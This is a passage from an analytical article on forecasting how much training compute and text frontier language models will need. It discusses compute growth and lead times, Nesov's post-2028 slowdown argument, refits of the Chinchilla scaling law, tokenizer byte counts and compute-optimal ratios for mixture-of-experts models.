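Without longer runs, growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x (5 divided by 1.4). Epoch AI also says that training time has contributed about a third of total scaling since 2018, which would mean a larger drop, to about 2.9x. The two estimates cover different periods, and both may be too pessimistic because they don't account for developers adding chips faster to compensate. In an earlier breakdown by Epoch, more hardware already accounted for about 40% of compute growth among the ten largest models.

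### Construction times

The chips and buildings for larger runs also take longer to arrive. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI estimated how lead times, the delay between planning a project and deploying the resulting model, grow with the size of the investment:

| Step | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
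| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. The article argues that this slows growth because investors prefer to scale up in stages and see the returns from one stage before paying for the next. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2x a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 after allowing for lead times.

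This argument applies to a company's total stock of compute. The largest training run can grow faster for a while if the company shifts chips to it from other work, and the article projected that this would allow 5x growth to continue until 2026 or 2027. The size of the delay is also uncertain. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and according to the article, lead times might grow by only four months for each tenfold increase.

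### Nesov's case for a slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expects growth to fall abruptly when developers can no longer increase their budgets. He compares the systems used, or due to be used, for training at two-year intervals:

| Year | Training system | Speed (FLOP per second) | Compute of a run (FLOP) | Cost of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
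| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁶ | $4 billion to $5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁷ | $22 billion to $28 billion |
| 2028 | projected | 1.5 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁸ | $140 billion |

The speed of the largest system grows about 3.55x a year, and its cost about 2.35x. Nesov considers a $140 billion system in 2028 "still borderline plausible". But on the same trend, a system would cost $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will fund unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as hardware price-performance improves, about 1.4x a year. Compute grows about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and at 1.4x a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

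Readers of the post objected that growth would not fall so far. One estimated growth of about 1.56x a year from larger chip production and better chips, and added that Nvidia's profit margins could shrink, which would make compute cheaper. The reply was that removing the margin could cut the cost of a system by at most 60%, which saves less than three of the 22 years. That answers the point about margins, but it assumes that budgets then stay flat for two decades. A company with growing revenue could keep increasing its budget, even if much more slowly than before.

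The argument therefore depends on whether AI revenue is enough to pay for the next system. So far, spending has kept pace. The largest known data centre in Epoch AI's 2026 summary, built by Anthropic and Amazon at New Carlisle, cost about $35 billion, more than Nesov expected for a 2026 system. But its computing power, equivalent to about 700,000 H100 chips, is around a third less than he expected.

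At Nesov's prices, the ceiling of 1% of world output probably wouldn't constrain the 2022 projection before 2030, although investors might refuse to pay well before spending reached it. The projection's median for 2030 is 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, close to the run Nesov expects from a $140 billion system in 2028. After two more years of falling hardware prices, an equivalent system would cost about $70 billion. A run at the top of the projection's 2030 interval would need a system costing about $420 billion, or roughly 0.4% of world output.

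These approaches give very different values for 2030:

| Basis | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Median of the 2022 projection | 4.7 × 10²⁸ |
| Nesov's 2028 run, then 1.4x a year | about 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Epoch AI's estimate of what is feasible | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Grok 4, then 4x a year | about 5 × 10²⁹ |
| Grok 4, then 5x a year | about 1.6 × 10³⁰ |

The highest compute value is more than 30 times the lowest, but the token counts differ by a little under sixfold because compute-optimal tokens grow with the square root of compute. Continued growth of 5x a year looks unrealistic. The resulting run would be almost twice as large as the feasibility study's central estimate for chips allows, and close to the top of its range for power. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need growth of about 3.3x a year from Grok 4, which allows for some of the slowdowns described above. That seems a better central value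 for 2030 than the median in Epoch's token forecast, though it is still an estimate of what developers could do if they paid for it.

### Undisclosed runs in 2026

It is hard to tell whether growth has already slowed. If training compute had grown 4x a year since GPT-3, the largest run would use about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026, and at 5x a year it would use about 8 × 10²⁷. But the largest run listed in Epoch AI's September 2026 summary was Grok 4, which was more than a year old and used a quarter of the lower figure. Either developers stopped scaling up their largest runs, or they have trained larger models without publishing enough for outsiders to estimate the compute.

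Larger runs were possible. If every chip at the New Carlisle site ran for 100 days at 40% of its maximum speed, the site would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 16-bit arithmetic, nearly five times Grok 4's total and slightly above the 4x line. This doesn't show that anyone has done such a run, since companies also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments.

Epoch AI's newer estimates are mostly about chips and spending. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the total compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models for users), so a forecaster can't infer the size of a single training run from it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Using a company's total compute as C would greatly overestimate its demand for text.

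The totals are still useful for checking growth. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page that lists its recent research, has these estimates from June to November 2026:

- The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024.
- The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year.
- Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

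If the largest run grows 5x a year while the supply of chips grows 2.5x, its share of the world's AI compute doubles every year. Developers can sustain this growth for some years because their runs start from a small share, but not indefinitely. Epoch posts collected in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* also predict that no data centre will have much more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that the largest site's capacity will return to trend in late 2027 or early 2028. A developer that wanted a much larger run before then would have to spread it over several sites or train for longer.

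### Which compute to count

A forecaster still has to split total training compute between pretraining and later stages such as reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Writing the attempts and training on them both use compute, but they add no demand for human text beyond the problems themselves.

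Epoch's researchers estimate that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. They think this is because OpenAI could improve its models more by adding reinforcement learning to a smaller model than by scaling up pretraining again. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Epoch's Josh You says that companies are also "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training methods. The article adds that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet didn't seem much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. If so, developers had less reason to make their next pretraining runs as large as their chips allowed.

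Outsiders mostly can't measure how developers divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss gives only the total chip-hours for each model, and Epoch AI's summary gives only a total for Grok 4. In 2025, Nesov saw no public evidence that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers kept helping beyond a very modest amount of training. He expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028. Until then, forecasters have to assume how compute is divided, and they should state that assumption.

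If a share f of training compute goes to pretraining, the projected number of tokens is multiplied by the square root of f. If compute grows 4.5x a year, pretraining reaches the full amount of compute ln(1/f) / ln(4.5) years later than projected.

| Pretraining share f | Tokens compared with f = 1 | Delay at 4.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.95x | about 1 month |
| 50% | 0.71x | about half a year |
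| 20% | 0.45x | about 13 months |
| 10% | 0.32x | about 18 months |

For example, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP needs about 410 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio if all of it is pretraining, and about 290 trillion if half of it is reinforcement learning. With compute growing 4.5x a year, that split delays the need for 410 trillion tokens by about half a year. At the 1.4x a year Nesov expects after 2028, the delay would be about two years.

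These delays apply only if f stays constant. If developers move compute out of pretraining year after year, demand for text grows more slowly. Suppose f falls from 90% to 50% over three years while total compute grows 4.5x a year. Pretraining compute then grows only about 3.7x a year, and a forecast based on total compute growth would overestimate token demand by more each year.

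## Converting compute into tokens with a compute-optimal ratio

After estimating training compute, a forecaster converts it into tokens. The calculation is for a dense model trained to reach the lowest possible loss. D is the total number of tokens processed, including repeats.

### Deriving the formula

Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the loss L of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, as a sum of three terms:

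L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text, since no model can predict natural text perfectly. A / N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B / D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments.

The compute budget adds the constraint C = 6 × N × D. About two of the six operations per parameter per token run the model forwards to predict the next token, and about four work backwards to calculate how each parameter should change. With C fixed, doubling the number of training tokens means halving the number of parameters.

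The best value of D follows in three steps:

1. Replace N with C / (6D), which leaves D as the only unknown: L = E + A × (6D/C)^α + B / D^β.
2. Find the D at which the loss stops falling. More text lowers the last term but raises the middle one, because the model has to shrink. Setting the derivative of L with respect to D to zero gives α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β.
3. Solve for D:

D = (βB / αA)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

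Tokens therefore grow as C^s, where s = α/(α+β), and parameters grow as C^(1−s). A higher α, the exponent for model size, raises s because the part of the loss due to limited model size shrinks faster as models grow, so the developer can use more of any extra compute on text.

If α and β are equal, s is one half, so tokens and parameters both grow with the square root of compute and their ratio stays constant. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which contains the same derivation, notes that this equal growth requires equal exponents. If the exponents differ, the tokens-per-parameter ratio scales as C^(2s−1).

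With a constant ratio r = D/N, the constraint becomes C = 6D²/r, and so:

D = √(r × C / 6)

Villalobos and colleagues use this formula with r = 20. For the two amounts of compute that matter most in their paper, it gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | 20 × C / 6 | Tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 13 trillion | 650 billion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 1.7 × 10²⁹ | 410 trillion | 20 trillion |

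The token estimate scales with the square root of the ratio, so overestimating the ratio by a factor of two would raise the estimate by only 41%. The larger model would have 50 times the parameters of Llama 3.1-405B.

### Where the 20 comes from

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute in three ways:

- **Training curves.** They trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths of training. At 1,500 levels of compute, they found which run had the lowest loss. Tokens grew as C^0.50.
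- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes within each one. A parabola through the losses showed the best size for each budget. Tokens grew as C^0.51.
- **Loss equation.** They fitted the three-term equation above to the final losses from both sets of experiments. Tokens grew as C^0.54.

The ratio of 20 matches the training-curve estimates, which run from 8 billion tokens for a model with 400 million parameters (20 per parameter) to 216 trillion for one with 10 trillion parameters (almost 22). For a model with 175 billion parameters, the paper's table gives 3.7 trillion tokens, but its text gives 4.2 trillion, or 24 per parameter.

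With Gopher's compute, the loss equation instead put the best model at 40 billion parameters, which would leave enough compute for 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the best size was between 40 and 70 billion and chose the top of that range for Chinchilla, partly because of the dataset they had. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which shows that 20 tokens per parameter is much better than Gopher's ratio of one. The team didn't train a 40-billion-parameter model, so the result doesn't show whether 20 is better than 60.

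### Refitting the loss equation

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) later found, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, that the loss equation disagreed with the other two methods because of a fitting error. They recovered 240 of the 400 or more runs from a scatter plot in the original paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its point, and its loss, to within about 0.01, from the point's colour. Then they refitted the same equation.

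The table below uses each set of published constants to calculate the compute-optimal number of tokens.

| Constants | α | β | Tokens grow as | At Gopher's compute (5.8 × 10²³) | At 5 × 10²⁵ | At 5 × 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | C^0.54 | 2.4 trillion | 27 trillion | 1,150 trillion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | C^0.49 | 1.3 trillion | 12 trillion | 340 trillion |
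| Constant ratio of 20 | | | C^0.50 | 1.4 trillion | 13 trillion | 410 trillion |

At 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the original constants imply more than three times as many tokens as the refitted ones. The original team averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting software stop before it reached the best fit. One of the team's lead authors has confirmed this. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the predicted loss from limited text by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

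The same error made the original result look far too precise. The paper gave an interval of 0.542 to 0.543 for the exponent s, but Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would require about 600,000 training runs. Their standard error for s is about 0.02, which gives an 80% interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.51. Over the extrapolation from 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the largest budget in the fixed-budget experiments, to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, that interval makes the token count uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The refitted estimate of 340 trillion tokens could therefore be 230 to 500 trillion, a range that includes the 410 trillion from a constant ratio.

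Besiroglu also co-wrote the token forecast that relies on the ratio of 20, so he had some stake in the result. But the refit removes a conflict within the original data, and the old constants are hard to defend after the original team's admission. A forecaster who copies those constants from the Chinchilla paper will overestimate token demand at large scales.

### Testing the ratio on other data

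The best ratio is hard to measure because the loss changes little near the optimum. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), a paper from the chip company Cerebras, reports experiments on models with 111, 256 and 590 million parameters. The loss was quite stable between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter and lowest between 20 and 30. Most of the differences were within the 0.35% variation between repeated runs.

The refitted equation leads to the same conclusion at large scale. If a developer with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP used half the optimal number of tokens and a model twice the optimal size, the loss would match that of an optimal run with about 16% less compute. A fourfold error in the ratio of tokens to parameters therefore wastes less than a fifth of the compute, but it changes the token forecast by a factor of two.

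The parameter counts of the models in the Chinchilla experiments are themselves uncertain. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the counts listed in the original paper differ by up to 15.2% from those calculated from the models' stated dimensions. They repeated the refit with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter with all three. The ratio fell slightly as compute grew, by 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase. If it kept falling at those rates from 20 at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, it would be between 11 and 16 at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

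Meta found a higher ratio of tokens to parameters when it planned Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes test models trained with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. Extrapolating from these to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Meta estimated that the compute-optimal model would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 per parameter. Meta then trained Llama 3.1-405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter.

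The equation printed in Meta's report doesn't reproduce that result. It gives the optimal number of tokens as 0.29 × C^0.53, or only 10.5 trillion tokens (17 per parameter) at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Rounding in the two constants can explain only part of the gap. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, a LessWrong post, reads a point off Meta's chart at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and 100 billion tokens, which is 20 per parameter. The printed equation gives only 70 billion tokens at that compute, so its constants look too low, and 41 tokens per parameter is probably the better reading of Meta's results at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

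*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study of data selection by researchers at Apple, found a much lower optimal ratio of about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, with no trend with compute. The researchers trained over 500 models, 53 for each dataset, to compare ways of choosing web pages. They measured loss on the text of standard benchmarks, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues measured it on the training text, so the two optimal ratios needn't match.

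Text quality may also explain the difference. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, researchers at DeepSeek found that a lower ratio is best when the training data is of higher quality. This fits the derivation, in which the best ratio with equal exponents is (B/A)^(1/α). Anything that helps a model learn more from each token lowers B and therefore the ratio. With α at 0.35, a 10% fall in B cuts the ratio by about a quarter. The ratio therefore depends partly on the text and how a developer trains on it, and it could fall as filtering improves.

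These ratios imply the following for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP:

| Tokens per parameter | Basis | Tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Apple's data-selection study | 300 trillion | 28 trillion |
| 20 | Chinchilla | 410 trillion | 20 trillion |
| 41 | Meta's projection for Llama 3 | 585 trillion | 14 trillion |

The highest token estimate is a little under twice the lowest. The compute at which 400 trillion tokens is optimal ranges from 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP at a ratio of 41 to 8.7 × 10²⁸ at a ratio of 11. If training compute grows 4x a year, it would cover that gap in just under a year. A ratio of 20 is a reasonable central value, and uncertainty about it matters less than uncertainty about compute growth.

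### Testing the square root

The effect of an error in the exponent s grows with the length of the extrapolation, while an error in a constant ratio has the same effect at every scale. The fixed-budget experiments went up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training Chinchilla tested the result at about 200 times that compute, and a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use 17 million times as much compute as the largest of those experiments.

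*Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* compares the exponents from several developers and concludes that the best ratio at higher compute could be between 20 and 200 tokens per parameter. The table below uses each exponent to extrapolate the ratio from 20 at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, where most of the experiments roughly agree, to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

| Tokens grow as | Basis | Tokens per parameter at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Tokens |
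|---|---|---|---|
| C^0.47 | DeepSeek | 7 | 250 trillion |
| C^0.50 | Constant ratio | 20 | 410 trillion |
| C^0.53 | Meta, Llama 3 | 54 | 670 trillion |
| C^0.54 | Original Chinchilla loss equation | 76 | 790 trillion |
| C^0.59 | Imbue, an AI company | 400 | 1,800 trillion |

The number of tokens varies by a factor of 3.2 between exponents of 0.47 and 0.54. At 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute of Llama 3.1-405B, the same exponents would give about 9 trillion and 17 trillion tokens, a factor of only 1.9. Imbue's exponent is the outlier. It comes from a chart in a blog post, in which the best ratio rises from about 12 to about 28 over a hundredfold increase in compute, a small range for such a long extrapolation.

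Small decisions in the analysis can move the exponent this much. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law studies, tested choices such as the form of the equation, the fitting software and the error measure. Each choice affected the final fit, and therefore the predicted optimal model size and amount of training text at the compute of Llama 3.1-405B.

One such choice is whether N includes the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the model can process. Embeddings make up a large share of a small model's parameters but very little of a large one's. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) counts only the parameters in a model's linear layers and treats the definition of N as central to its analysis. Schaeffer and colleagues report that α in that study rose from 0.072 to 0.152 when the count included the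 model's output layer.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how large the effect could be by adding a constant to the size of every Chinchilla model, or subtracting one, and refitting. Across constants of up to about 40 million parameters in either direction, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, while β showed no clear trend. With β at its refitted value of 0.37, s would range from about 0.35 to 0.57. The largest shifts are severe, since the smallest Chinchilla model has only 42 million parameters. The paper concludes that developers can still rely on the Chinchilla results. That seems fair for choosing a model near the scale of the experiments, but less so for a forecast that extends the fitted line by seven orders of magnitude.

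### Which experiments can determine the exponent

A study can also choose its training runs badly. If every model gets 20 tokens per parameter, parameters and tokens rise together, so the loss from limited size and the loss from limited text fall together. When α and β are nearly equal, the results can't show how much of the improvement came from each. Many pairs of A and B then fit the runs equally well but predict different losses at any other ratio, so the study can't identify the best ratio.

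*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, May 2026) turns this problem into a test that researchers can apply before training. The test checks whether a study's planned tokens-per-parameter ratios vary enough to keep the condition number of A and B at or below 100. The condition number measures how strongly small errors in the data can distort the fitted constants. Of 206 candidate studies, 24 fitted a law in both N and D and described their runs well enough to check. Eleven passed and 13 failed, three of them because they used a single ratio.

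The original Chinchilla experiments had more than five times the variation required to pass, covering 151 ratios from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter. A study with ratios of 20, 40, 100 and 200 had less than half the variation it needed. A study with only two ratios could pass by splitting 20 runs between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter. Passing doesn't guarantee correct constants. Most of the studies that failed had more than a quarter of the required variation, so their fits are weak but not useless.

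Kricheli and colleagues also trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, to compare two experimental designs. One used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined 10 model sizes with 12 dataset sizes in a grid, so the ratio varied freely. In 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, the grid gave better predictions for models left out of the fit.

On text from Wikipedia, optimal model size grew as C^0.36 in the design with fixed ratios and as C^0.68 in the design with the grid, so tokens would grow as C^0.64 and C^0.32, respectively. If both started from 20 tokens per parameter at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 4,200 trillion tokens under the fixed-ratio fit and 20 trillion under the grid fit.

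Neither exponent is suitable for forecasting. The models were tiny, and the grid fit put E at its lower limit of zero, which would mean that a good enough model could predict text perfectly. The grid's advantage was also much weaker in published data from other researchers' models, where runs spread over a range of sizes and datasets beat fixed-ratio runs in only 47% of comparisons across five collections of fully trained models, and in 50% across all ten collections. The paper is good evidence against taking an exponent from a small study with few ratios, but the Chinchilla exponent came from one of the better designs, and the paper gives no reason to replace it.

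*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) offers a theoretical case for the square root. It argues that α and β are both one third, whatever the model or data, and that only the constants A and B change. Tokens would then grow exactly as C^0.5, and the extra loss would fall as C^(−1/6). The paper tests this prediction on the Chinchilla results and on Farseer, a separate study of about a thousand models, and finds good agreement with both. The refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.348 and 0.366 with standard errors of 0.02, are slightly above one third.

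If the theory is right, all the uncertainty is in the ratio. With exponents of one third, the ratio is the cube of B/A, so a 10% error in B/A changes the ratio by a third and the number of tokens by about 15%. But both the results that agree with the theory and the evidence for other exponents come from small-scale experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the optimal model size grows more slowly at high compute, in which case larger runs would need more tokens than square-root scaling implies.

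The square root remains the best single choice, since the larger and better-designed studies give exponents on both sides of it. Exponents from 0.47 to 0.53 cover most of their results and give 250 to 670 trillion tokens at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A forecast that uses only 20 tokens per parameter leaves out this uncertainty.

### Counting in tokens or bytes

Tokens vary in length, so the same number of tokens can represent different amounts of text. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best ratio depends on token length. They trained 988 models with average token lengths set between 1 and 12 bytes, and 320 models with ordinary tokenisers. The models had between 50 million and 6.7 billion parameters.

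The best amount of English text was close to 60 bytes per parameter, whatever the length of the tokens. The optimal number of tokens per parameter is therefore about 60 divided by the average bytes per token. Chinchilla's 20 would be right for tokens of 3 bytes, while the tokeniser used for Llama 3 averages 4.57 bytes on English text. Applying the 60-byte rule at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP gives:

| Tokeniser | Bytes per token | Tokens per parameter | Tokens | Text in bytes |
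|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 1.01 | 59 | 700 trillion | 710 trillion |
| Llama 3's tokeniser | 4.57 | 13 | 330 trillion | 1,510 trillion |
| SuperBPE, whose tokens can span several words | 6.16 | 10 | 285 trillion | 1,750 trillion |

Each token takes the same compute to process however many bytes it contains, so a developer who uses longer tokens can train a larger model on fewer tokens but more text with the same compute. If developers switched to longer tokens, a forecaster who counted only tokens would see demand fall even though demand for text had risen.

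The growth with compute was again close to a square root. For ordinary tokenisers, the amount of text grew as C^0.501, with a 95% interval from 0.471 to 0.532. For the models with adjustable tokens, the exponent was 0.475, with an interval from 0.467 to 0.483. The fitted equation for ordinary tokenisers, which has its own constant factor, gives about 290 trillion tokens of Llama 3's length at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. These experiments went no higher than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so this estimate also relies on a very long extrapolation.

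The 60-byte rule doesn't hold for every language either. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the best ratio was 58 bytes per parameter for French, 76 for Arabic and 96 for Russian. Some scripts need more bytes for the same content. For example, a Hindi translation takes 2.6 times as many bytes as the English original. Limisiewicz and colleagues also trained single models on several languages together, which is closer to how developers train large models, and the best ratios converged on one value.

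Token length matters when a forecaster compares demand with supply. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of text in bytes and converted it at 4 bytes per token, based on one of OpenAI's tokenisers. They found that common tokenisers average between 2 and 5 bytes per token. Their demand formula uses a ratio measured with DeepMind's tokeniser, which has about a third as many distinct tokens as OpenAI's and so probably produces shorter ones. At 60 bytes of text per parameter and 4 bytes per token, the ratio would be 15 tokens per parameter instead of 20. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would then need about 350 trillion tokens, 13% fewer than their formula gives.

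## Adjusting the ratio for mixture-of-experts models

The formula D = √(20 × C / 6) assumes a dense model, but many of the largest recent models aren't dense. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which relates the tokens to each other, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with a set of networks called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token through the one or few with the highest scores. Different tokens go through different experts, so training still adjusts all the experts.

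A mixture-of-experts model therefore has two sizes. Its total parameters are all the parameters it stores, which determine how much it can learn. Its active parameters are the ones a single token uses, meaning the chosen experts plus the parts that every token passes through. Training compute depends on the active parameters, Nₐ:

C ≈ 6 × Nₐ × D

For the same compute, a mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion total and 10 billion active parameters can process ten times as many tokens as a dense model with 100 billion parameters. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, checked the formula by adding up the operations in each part of a mixture-of-experts model. The total was close to the formula's at every sparsity level, and the gap shrank as models grew. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) uses the same formula for its compute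 budgets.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Epoch AI lists it with 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute and 15 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters in total.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens predicted by the dense formula | √(20 × 3.4 × 10²⁴ / 6) | 3.4 trillion |
| Active parameters | 3.4 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 15 trillion) | 38 billion |
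| Tokens per active parameter | 15 trillion / 38 billion | about 400 |
| Tokens per total parameter | 15 trillion / 671 billion | about 22 |

The dense formula predicts less than a quarter of the text DeepSeek used. Using total parameters in the compute formula would be a worse mistake, because it would put training compute at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 18 times Epoch's figure.

DeepSeek's 400 tokens per active parameter is 20 times Chinchilla's ratio. Either the best ratio is higher for a mixture-of-experts model, or DeepSeek trained well past the best ratio, or both. A forecaster needs to separate the two explanations in a projection because the best ratio depends on the model's design, while overtraining is the developer's choice.

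### How the best ratio changes with sparsity

Nesov estimates that the best number of tokens per active parameter rises with sparsity, the share of a model that a token doesn't use. The estimate is about 3 times the ratio for a dense model when one expert in 8 is active, and about 6 times when one in 32 is active, as in DeepSeek-V3. At fixed compute, the number of tokens grows with the square root of this ratio, so these models would train on about 1.7 and 2.4 times as many tokens as a dense model.

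The direction of the change follows from the loss equation for dense models. Inactive parameters add capacity without using compute, which reduces the loss from limited model size. The developer can then lower total loss by moving some compute from active parameters to tokens.

Nesov read his figures off a chart by Abnar and colleagues at Apple, who trained models at seven sparsity levels from 0% to 98%, with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget, sparser models had a lower loss, more total parameters and fewer active ones at their optimum. The paper's text supports these trends but gives no multiples. Nesov's sparsity levels, 87.5% and 97%, also fall between the levels tested.

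The equation the same team fitted to its results gives smaller increases. At 10²⁰ FLOP, its constants imply multiples of 2.4 and 3.3 if the share of active experts is used in place of the share of active parameters. The equation is less reliable for very sparse models. It explained 99% of the variation in the data used to fit it, but only 68% in the held-out models with 98% sparsity.

Two other studies provide a check. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) fits a single equation to more than 280 dense and mixture-of-experts runs, with up to 2.7 billion active parameters, and lists the best number of active parameters and tokens for several compute budgets. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), from Amazon, fits an equation to models with up to 79 billion total parameters. For each study, the table compares the best number of tokens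 per active parameter for a mixture-of-experts model with the best number for a dense model under the same equation.

| Basis | Compute (FLOP) | 1 in 8 active | 1 in 32 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's reading of the Apple chart | 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ | 3x | 6x |
| Abnar and colleagues, fitted equation | 10²⁰ | 2.4x | 3.3x |
| Abnar and colleagues, fitted equation | 10²¹ | 1.8x | 2.1x |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 10²⁰ | 3.0x | 6.5x |
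| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 10²¹ | 2.3x | 4.0x |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 10²² | 1.7x | 2.4x |
| Sarkar and colleagues, fitted equation | 10²¹ | 3.6x | 7.8x |
| Sarkar and colleagues, fitted equation | 10²² | 3.7x | 8.0x |

The rows for Sarkar and colleagues assume experts a quarter of the width of an ordinary feed-forward network. Their dense baseline is an extrapolation, because the trends they report cover sparsities of 50% and above. The studies also measure sparsity differently. DeepSeek-V3 activates about one expert in 32 but one parameter in 18, because every token uses the attention layers.

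In all three studies, the best ratio rises with sparsity within the range of the experiments, but the results differ at larger budgets, which matter most for a forecast. For 32 experts, the multiple from Ludziejewski and colleagues falls from 6.5 to 2.4 as compute rises a hundredfold. It falls similarly under the Apple equation but barely falls under the Amazon equation.

In the equation from Ludziejewski and colleagues, compute-optimal tokens grow as C^0.48 for a dense model but only as C^0.37 for one with 32 experts. The two curves meet at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than Chinchilla's compute. Above that, the equation oddly implies fewer tokens for the mixture-of-experts model than for the dense one, and only about 0.3 times as many at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Extrapolating the equation would therefore lead a forecaster to make a large downward adjustment, whereas copying the 10²⁰ figures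 would lead to a large upward one.

Only the multiple from this study carries over, not the ratio. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained on heavily filtered educational web text, and their best dense ratio was only about 5 or 6 tokens per parameter. Their 32-expert model at 10²² FLOP needs 11 tokens per active parameter, still below Chinchilla's 20.

The best sparsity probably also changes with model size. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), which draws on 446 experiments, found that the best share of active parameters falls as total parameters grow. Larger models would then be sparser, which could offset some of the decline in the multiple.

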